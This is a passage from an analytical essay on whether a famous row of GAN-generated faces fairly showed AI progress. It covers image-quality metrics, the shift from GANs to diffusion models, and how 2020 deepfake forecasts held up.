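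Resolution is harder to judge. The difference in size partly reflects real progress, because producing a megapixel face was an achievement in itself. But the row usually shows all the panels at similar sizes. If a web page makes each one 256 pixels wide, every pixel of the 2014 face covers about 28 screen pixels, so the face looks like a mosaic, while each screen pixel of the 2017 face combines 16 of the original pixels. Shrinking the later faces hides faults in the hair and teeth, but it also hides most of the fine detail that made them remarkable. In this respect, the row makes the last two panels look less impressive than they were.

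The papers are unevenly spaced, at intervals of 17, 7, 16 and 14 months. DCGAN and CoGAN are only seven months apart, although they look a year apart in the row, and this may be one reason the faces improved less at that step. The intervals add up to 54 months, which is exactly the four and a half years in Goodfellow's caption.

The row leaves out some of the progress. With only one face per year, it cannot show whether a generator produces many different people or repeats the same few, a failure called mode collapse that later methods did much to prevent. It also cannot show StyleGAN's control over pose and hair.

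The HYPE tests on small CelebA faces partly show how much of the change remains once the unfair differences are removed, because the subject, size and colour were the same for every generator. The share of images that people misjudged still rose from about 4 percent for a Wasserstein GAN of 2017 to about half for StyleGAN, so the faces became far more convincing in under two years. The experiments on FFHQ also support the premise that methods were responsible, at least from 2017 on. No comparable evidence exists for the first three panels.

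A fairer picture would show a dozen random faces from each generator, sampled without truncation, with all the generators trained on the same photographs. The improvement would still be large but less tidy, and some of the later faces would have flaws such as melted earrings.

Even a fair row would start in 2014, which affects how fast progress looks. In an endnote about another chart in the same article, which compares AI and human test scores, Roser warns that the apparent speed depends partly on when researchers began comparing machines with people, and that an earlier start would have made progress in language understanding look much slower. The row likewise begins with the first faces made with a new method, which were far worse than the best artificial faces of the time. This starting point is fair for a caption about GAN progress, but misleading for a claim about how quickly anyone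 became able to fabricate a face.

### Whether faces were typical of AI

Brundage and colleagues warned that rapid progress on the most studied tasks was "not necessarily as significant as it first seems", because researchers often choose particularly tractable tasks. This is the main problem with generalising from the faces. They added that many areas of AI, including much of robotics, had changed much less over the previous decade, and that nobody should count on significant near-term progress on any given task.

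The criteria in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* suggest that faces were one of the easier cases. The report lists four signs that a task suits current AI: a perfect mathematical model or simulation of it exists, signals of progress come quickly, there is plenty of data showing the task done well, or the solution needs no broad understanding of the world. Face generation lacks a perfect simulation but largely meets the other three criteria. Researchers had hundreds of thousands of example photographs, they could judge a new sample at a glance, and an aligned portrait requires little knowledge of anything outside the frame.

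This warning was in the text around the picture, so it was easily lost when people copied the faces or cited the page. Brockman didn't mention it in his testimony. The press was somewhat more careful. Open Culture's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Realistic Photos of People, None of Whom Actually Exist* (2018) quotes James Vincent of The Verge, who cautioned that "you can't doctor any image in any way you like with the same fidelity".

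Karras and colleagues had been more cautious about the fourth face than the people who reprinted it. Four months before the report called such images nearly indistinguishable from photographs, they wrote that there was "a long way to true photorealism" and that the fine structure of their images needed work. This conflicts with the report less than it seems to, because they were discussing all their subjects and were more hopeful about celebrity faces than about the rest. The report's description was also close to accurate for faces at thumbnail size. But treating the fourth panel as a sign of what GANs could do with pictures in general went against the judgement of Karras and colleagues.

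Generated images of objects also improved quickly. Goodfellow's 2018 slides follow the faces with "<2 Years of Progress on ImageNet", a row of object images from three papers. The first paper divided the kinds of object among several generators, while the second used one generator for all of them. The Morning Paper's *Large scale GAN training for high fidelity natural image synthesis* (2019) reports that BigGAN raised the best inception score for such images from 52.5 to 166.3, while real photographs score 233. This increase closed 63 percent of the gap. The article still found the results uneven, with very good dogs, a butterfly that wasn't quite right, and a burger whose lettuce turned into melted cheese.

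BigGAN's score, like the faces, needs careful interpretation. Making batches eight times larger raised the score by 46 percent, and making layers 50 percent wider raised it another 21 percent. Together, these gains bring it from 52.5 to about 93. Much of the remaining rise probably came from truncation, which improves the score but makes the images less varied. The progress on objects is good evidence that GANs were improving on more than faces, but it is not evidence of progress in robotics or reasoning.

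### Whether the improvement would continue

Brockman based his case for further progress mainly on computing power. The amount used in the largest AI training runs had been doubling every 3.5 months for six years, and OpenAI expected the trend to continue for at least another five. Brockman did not claim to know whether that would be enough for artificial general intelligence, and thought it unwise to be confident either way.

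The faces are an odd illustration of that case. Computing power that doubles every 3.5 months grows more than 100-fold in two years, but the computation for Nvidia's final face model only a little more than doubled in the two years between the 2017 generator and StyleGAN2. Face generation in those years improved mostly through better designs and a lot of experimenting, so progress could have stalled while computing power grew, or continued without that growth.

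Others admired the progress but were less sure about the future. The Morning Paper said that Goodfellow's rows "really bring home how fast things are improving", but suggested that BigGAN was probably on the upper slopes of an S-curve, where gains shrink until somebody finds a new approach. It added that this could well be wrong, given the recent pace. A month later, *Open Questions about Generative Adversarial Networks* (Odena, 2019) used a similar row of object images to show improvements arriving "almost too quickly to keep up with". But Odena, then at Google Brain, also wrote that "less has happened" by other measures. Researchers still disagreed widely about how to evaluate GANs, and image-generation benchmarks seemed "somewhat saturated".

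Roser was more optimistic about AI as a whole and saw no signs in 2022 that the underlying trends would soon reach a limit. Roser based this on growth in investment and computing power, not on the nine images, and left open whether progress on language would slow down or even end.

A generated face can't look more realistic than a photograph, so a row of faces can show only so much progress. Once the newest face passes for a photograph at thumbnail size, later ones look much the same, whether the technology has stalled or is advancing faster than ever. Roser could continue the series only by changing what it showed, first with an image from a different kind of model and then with a picture of a dog. The added images show that AI could by then draw almost anything a person described, which was a bigger advance than another portrait would have been. But the longer series can't show how fast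 that advance was, because a crowned Pomeranian and a blurry grey face can't be measured on the same scale.

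## How well the illustration held up

A reader could draw three forecasts from the row of faces: that generated faces would keep improving at the same rate, that other kinds of generated images would improve too, and that AI as a whole was advancing just as fast. The forecast about faces was the least accurate. The one about other images came true, but mostly through a method other than GANs.

### Faces after 2019

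Between October 2017 and December 2019, Nvidia's changes lowered FID on full-size FFHQ faces by 65 percent, from 8.04 to 2.84. Over the next 26 months the score fell by only 29 percent, to 2.02 with *StyleGAN-XL*. At the earlier rate it would have reached about 1.0.

Even this smaller gain may not have been visible. *Scalable High-Resolution Pixel-Space Image Synthesis with Hourglass Diffusion Transformers* (2024) also scores these generators with a variant of FID that uses the same formula but takes its features from DINOv2, a network trained without labels on a large, varied collection of images. By that measure, StyleGAN-XL's faces were slightly worse than those of the older StyleGAN2, with a score of 270 against 253.

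The case for switching to DINOv2 comes from Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*. More than 1,000 paid participants gave 207,000 judgements on images from 41 generators. They saw one image at a time, either generated or from the training photographs, and decided whether it was real. For 256×256 faces, the results can be set beside FID scores from Huang and colleagues and from *Efficient Image Generation with Variadic Attention Heads* (2022), which introduced a GAN called StyleNAT:

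| Model | Type | FID | Images people misjudged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| StyleNAT | GAN | 2.05 | 30% |
| StyleGAN-XL | GAN | 2.19 | 16% |
| StyleGAN2 | GAN | 3.78 | 20% |
| Latent diffusion | Diffusion | 4.98 | 19% |

Guessing would give 50 percent. StyleNAT has the best FID and also fooled people most often, so FID is of some use here. But StyleGAN-XL fooled people no more often than StyleGAN2, despite a much better FID. (The human test used the version of StyleGAN2 with adaptive distortion, so that row is not an exact match.) DINOv2 doesn't resolve this for faces either, because its score in the same study was far better for StyleGAN-XL than for StyleGAN2, which doesn't match the human results.

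Stein and colleagues also mapped which parts of an image affect FID. In portraits, these were typically the parts that matched the object class the network predicted, rather than the face. *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2022) shows that matching the mix of predicted classes between generated and real images lowers FID substantially without improving any image. It also describes a small GAN that matched StyleGAN2's FID with the help of an ImageNet network, although people rated its images as worse.

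The room left for improvement in 2019 depended on the viewer. Untrained people did no better than chance at telling selected StyleGAN2 faces from real ones, so still portraits could hardly have become more convincing to them. Stein's participants, who had a training period, still judged 70 percent of images correctly with the most convincing generator. Careful viewers could therefore have noticed further progress, but FID was a poor guide to it.

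Long training times may have discouraged more work at full size. StyleNAT scored 4.17 at 1024×1024, worse than StyleGAN2, but its developers trained that version only once and did not tune it, because a run took about a month on a machine with A100 GPUs.

Some researchers who work with faces no longer trust FID. *FLUID* (2025), which disguises people's identities in photographs, calls FID inappropriate for judging face images and instead uses human ratings and a check that software can still find the face.

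### The thousand classes of ImageNet

In 2018, Brock, Donahue and Simonyan described generating varied, high-resolution images from ImageNet as "an elusive goal". Their generator, BigGAN, improved the best FID at 128×128 from 18.65 to 7.4. A single network had to generate images of a thousand classes, using an input label to determine which one.

Training BigGAN took between 128 and 512 cores of Google's specialised processors, and it kept collapsing. According to The Morning Paper, strong constraints on the discriminator could prevent the collapse, but they dramatically reduced quality. Brock and colleagues got their best results by letting training collapse late, when the generator was already good enough. Training stayed stable for far longer on a private collection of 292 million photographs, so variety in the data did not always make training harder.

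StyleGAN did much worse on varied pictures. In short training runs on 128×128 ImageNet images, StyleGAN3 had an FID of 53.57, although it scored below 3 on megapixel faces. Several features that suited faces were a poor fit:

- The version that could rotate its pictures produced kaleidoscope-like patterns.
- Regularisation that helps on a single subject can do harm on a mixture of subjects.
- The latent code of 512 numbers was far too long, since one estimate puts the real variation among ImageNet photographs at about 40 dimensions.

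StyleGAN-XL cut the code to 64 numbers and gave the discriminators features from a network already trained to recognise objects. FID fell to 22.98, but the generator produced nearly the same picture every time it received a given label. Recall, the share of real images within the generator's range, was 0.004. Starting from ready-made numerical descriptions of each class raised recall to 0.15, and further changes brought FID down to 12.24. StyleGAN-XL concluded that the main problem had been the training method, not the style-based design. GANs could therefore generate varied scenes, but it took more than three years after the first StyleGAN and help from networks already trained to recognise the objects.

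### How diffusion models overtook GANs

By then a different method had taken the lead on ImageNet. A diffusion model learns to remove noise. In training, software mixes a photograph $x_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\;x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ sets the proportions, from almost pure photograph to almost pure noise. The network $\epsilon_\theta$ receives the mixture and the step number $t$, and tries to predict the noise. Its loss is the squared error:

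$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t) - \epsilon\|^2\right]$$

Suppose a pixel has the value 0.5, the noise is −1 and $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.64. The mixture is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.2. If the network correctly predicts −1, solving for the pixel gives (−0.2 + 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. If it predicts −0.8, the result is 0.35. No network can recover a whole photograph from heavy noise in one step, so the program makes a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time, in up to several hundred steps.

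There is no discriminator, so training has one loss and a target that doesn't shift as a second network is trained. Every photograph contributes to the loss, so ignoring a whole kind of image, as a collapsed GAN does, raises it. Generation is slower, though, because each picture needs many passes through the network.

Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, thought GANs were ahead partly because researchers had spent years refining GAN architectures, and partly because GANs could trade variety for quality. They gave diffusion models both advantages. They used BigGAN's blocks for changing resolution and a layer similar to StyleGAN's adaptive normalisation. In a separate comparison, that layer lowered FID from 15.08 to 13.06.

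The diffusion model's substitute for truncation was *classifier guidance*. A second network learns to recognise objects in noisy images. At each step, the program uses this network's gradient to make the picture look more like a chosen class, such as a corgi, by an adjustable amount. On 256×256 ImageNet images, guidance lowered FID from 10.94 to 4.59 and recall from 0.63 to 0.52. Making the guidance ten times stronger raised precision but cut recall to 0.32. BigGAN-deep, a deeper version of BigGAN, had an FID of 6.95 and a recall of 0.28. Even with 25 steps instead of 250, the diffusion model had an FID of 5.44.

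GANs briefly took the lead back. The last row of this table comes from *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (2022):

| Model | Date | FID, 256×256 | FID, 512×512 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BigGAN-deep | 2018 | 6.95 | 8.43 |
| Guided diffusion | May 2021 | 4.59 | 7.72 |
| Guided diffusion with a separate enlarging model | May 2021 | 3.94 | 3.85 |
| StyleGAN-XL (GAN) | February 2022 | 2.30 | 2.41 |
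| Diffusion transformer | December 2022 | 2.27 | 3.04 |

StyleGAN-XL and the diffusion transformer had similar FID scores at the end of 2022, though StyleGAN-XL was still ahead at the larger image size. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Image Synthesis with GANs* (2023) called the two models comparable in quality and pointed out that the diffusion transformer needed 675 million parameters, compared with StyleGAN-XL's 166 million.

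People saw a bigger difference in the tests by Stein and colleagues, misjudging 29 percent of images from the diffusion transformer and 16 percent from BigGAN. Diffusion models did significantly better than GANs on ImageNet, bedrooms and small object photographs, but the two did not differ significantly on faces. The change of method therefore improved realism least for faces, the subject of the famous row of images.

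The switch to diffusion models did far more to widen the range of subjects. Dhariwal and Nichol suggested that captions could steer a diffusion model as labels did. Google's Imagen, which produced the last image in Roser's series, is a diffusion model that works from captions. The field did not move directly from GANs to diffusion models, since the first DALL-E (2021) was neither and built its pictures piece by piece, much as a language model generates text. Still, anyone who looked at the row in 2018 and expected machines to make convincing pictures of almost anything within a few years was right, even if they expected GANs to do it.

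### What researchers expected

Alec Radford, who led the work on DCGAN, was less impressed. He said in Scientific American's *Spot the Fake*, from around early 2018, that GAN images looked realistic "at a glance" but were still far from true photorealism, and that high-quality video was even further off.

The forecast was too pessimistic about aligned portraits, since StyleGAN2 was producing many faces that passed for photographs about two years later. It was a good forecast for pictures in general. BigGAN's burgers and butterflies were still visibly wrong in 2018, and the later breakthrough came largely from methods other than GANs. Karras and colleagues did better because they were more hopeful about celebrity faces than about other subjects, and they were right about both.

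The Morning Paper's 2019 guess that further gains might need a new approach also seems to have held up, though StyleGAN-XL showed that GANs could still improve well beyond BigGAN. *Efficient Diffusion Models for Vision* (2022) predicted that diffusion models would completely replace GANs in the near future, provided their computing demands stayed manageable. Diffusion models did replace GANs in the leading general systems, but not everywhere.

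### GANs and faces in 2025 and 2026

GANs are still used where speed, control or a known benchmark matters more than range. The 2025 baseline by Huang and colleagues makes a face in one pass, while the diffusion models they list take between 79 and 500. In 2025 and 2026, researchers also used StyleGAN models to make extra iris images and to study how neural networks represent gloss. People who build detectors still need GAN faces to test them on. *Open-World Deepfake Attribution via Confidence-Aware Asymmetric Learning* (2025) generates some with StyleGAN-XL, alongside images from several diffusion models. According to Goodfellow, many image systems also still use adversarial training as a component.

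General image generators can now depict a person the user names, which the GANs in the row could not do. According to Our World in Data, the newest systems in 2022 often refused to generate human faces, to prevent abuse. By 2025, Kramer and colleagues could use ChatGPT to make pictures of familiar people that viewers could not tell from photographs. Users can also ask for a pose, a setting or a group in words, whereas a StyleGAN trained on FFHQ always produces one centred head. However, the experiments on realism mostly show one face at a time, so they do not establish how convincing the groups and unusual poses are.

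### The deepfake forecasts of 2020

By 2020 analysts were asking what convincing fakes would do to politics. Hwang (2020), in *Deepfakes*, written for a NATO-accredited research centre, and in a second report that year for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), made a careful case that the danger was narrower than people feared. The argument had three main steps:

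1. Simple fakes would get easier to make as developers turned the technology into apps.
2. Popular apps would also flood the internet with examples, which researchers could use to train detectors. Detection could therefore keep crude fakes largely at bay.
3. The greater threat would come from a few well-resourced groups that built their own models. Even they would face limits, because training took time and a convincing fake needed plenty of footage of its target.

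Fakes became easier to make, as predicted, but detection has gone worse than Hwang hoped. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) collected fakes that had circulated online in 2024 and tested existing detectors on them. It scored the detectors by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The open-source detectors' AUC was 45 percent lower for images, 48 percent lower for audio and 50 percent lower for video than on the academic datasets they were first tested on. None scored above 0.58. The likely reason is that they had learned quirks of the academic datasets that current fakes don't share. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026) also reports a drop for one detector, from about 99 percent on controlled datasets to about 80 percent on fakes collected from the internet.

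Paid and newer tools do better. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.915 on the 1,975 images of the 2024 benchmark, compared with 0.90 for the best commercial detector and 0.56 for the best open-source one. The new system's balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on real and fake images, was 86.9 percent. If it erred equally often on both, it would wrongly flag about 131 of every 1,000 real images. This accuracy is useful to a journalist checking one image but hardly enough to keep fakes off a whole platform.

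Hwang anticipated this weakness, writing in the NATO paper that detectors often fail on fakes from unfamiliar generators. But the paper treats such generators as available only to sophisticated attackers, and in practice new ones kept reaching the general public. *Deepfakes* (2020), a two-page briefing from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), was more accurate in stating that improvements were making fakes harder to detect.

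The limits in the third step have weakened most. Hwang wrote that machine learning models "cannot be used to simulate anyone and anything", which was fair when each target needed a new training run. General-purpose generators removed much of that work, and people have since made fake sexual images of private individuals, including school pupils, who have no public archive of footage. Helmus (2022) still held in *Artificial Intelligence, Deepfakes, and Disinformation* that well-crafted deepfakes required high-end computing, time, money and skill.

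Hwang's stronger argument was that realism alone does not make a fake effective, because investigators can check the story around it. In May 2023, a picture of an explosion near the Pentagon, reportedly AI-generated, spread widely and briefly moved the US stock market. CSIS's *Crossing the Deepfake Rubicon* judges the harm ultimately nominal. The picture did not require a famous face or, as far as anyone has shown, a custom model.

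### AI as a whole

It is harder to test whether the row was a fair sign of progress in AI generally, because fields differ so much. In Roser's comparison of human and machine test scores, handwriting and speech recognition took more than a decade to approach human level, while systems overtook people on some newer tests within a few years. Language systems improved especially fast after 2019. In 2022 Roser was impressed that Google's PaLM could explain jokes, but noted that AI could not yet write long, coherent texts, which language models can now do. Deepfake detection looked nearly solved on academic datasets but turned out not to be. Brundage and colleagues had warned in 2018 that much of robotics was changing slowly.

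The best case for the row as an early signal is that progress in face generation had the same causes as progress in image recognition and language models. All three relied on large neural networks, gradient-based training and fast processors. Roser reports that the largest training run of 2022 used more than five million times as much computation as the largest of 2012. Methods also spread between fields. For example, the diffusion transformer of 2022 replaced the usual image network with the type used in language models. On this view, the faces were where ordinary people could first see a general change.

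Researchers had picked faces because they made a good demonstration. Jaakko Lehtinen, who worked on the 2017 generator, told Scientific American that the team chose them as its "prime example" because people find it easy to judge the results. Faces were also unusually easy to model, and a row of StyleGAN's attempts at ImageNet would not have been impressive.

Suppose 20 fields of AI each have an independent 10 percent chance of dramatic progress. Someone looking for a striking example would find at least one with probability $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or 88 percent. If each field's chance were 50 percent, they would be almost certain to find one. A single striking row of pictures chosen this way is therefore only about 1.1 times as likely when AI is advancing broadly as when it isn't, so it is almost no evidence of broad progress.

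The probability of finding at least four fast-moving fields is 13 percent in the slow world and more than 99 percent in the fast one, a ratio of about 7.5. In this respect, Brockman's testimony to Congress, which listed translation, speech recognition and games as well as faces, was a much better argument than the picture. The real ratio would be smaller because these fields shared methods and so were not independent, but those shared methods are also the main reason to expect progress in one field to spread to others.
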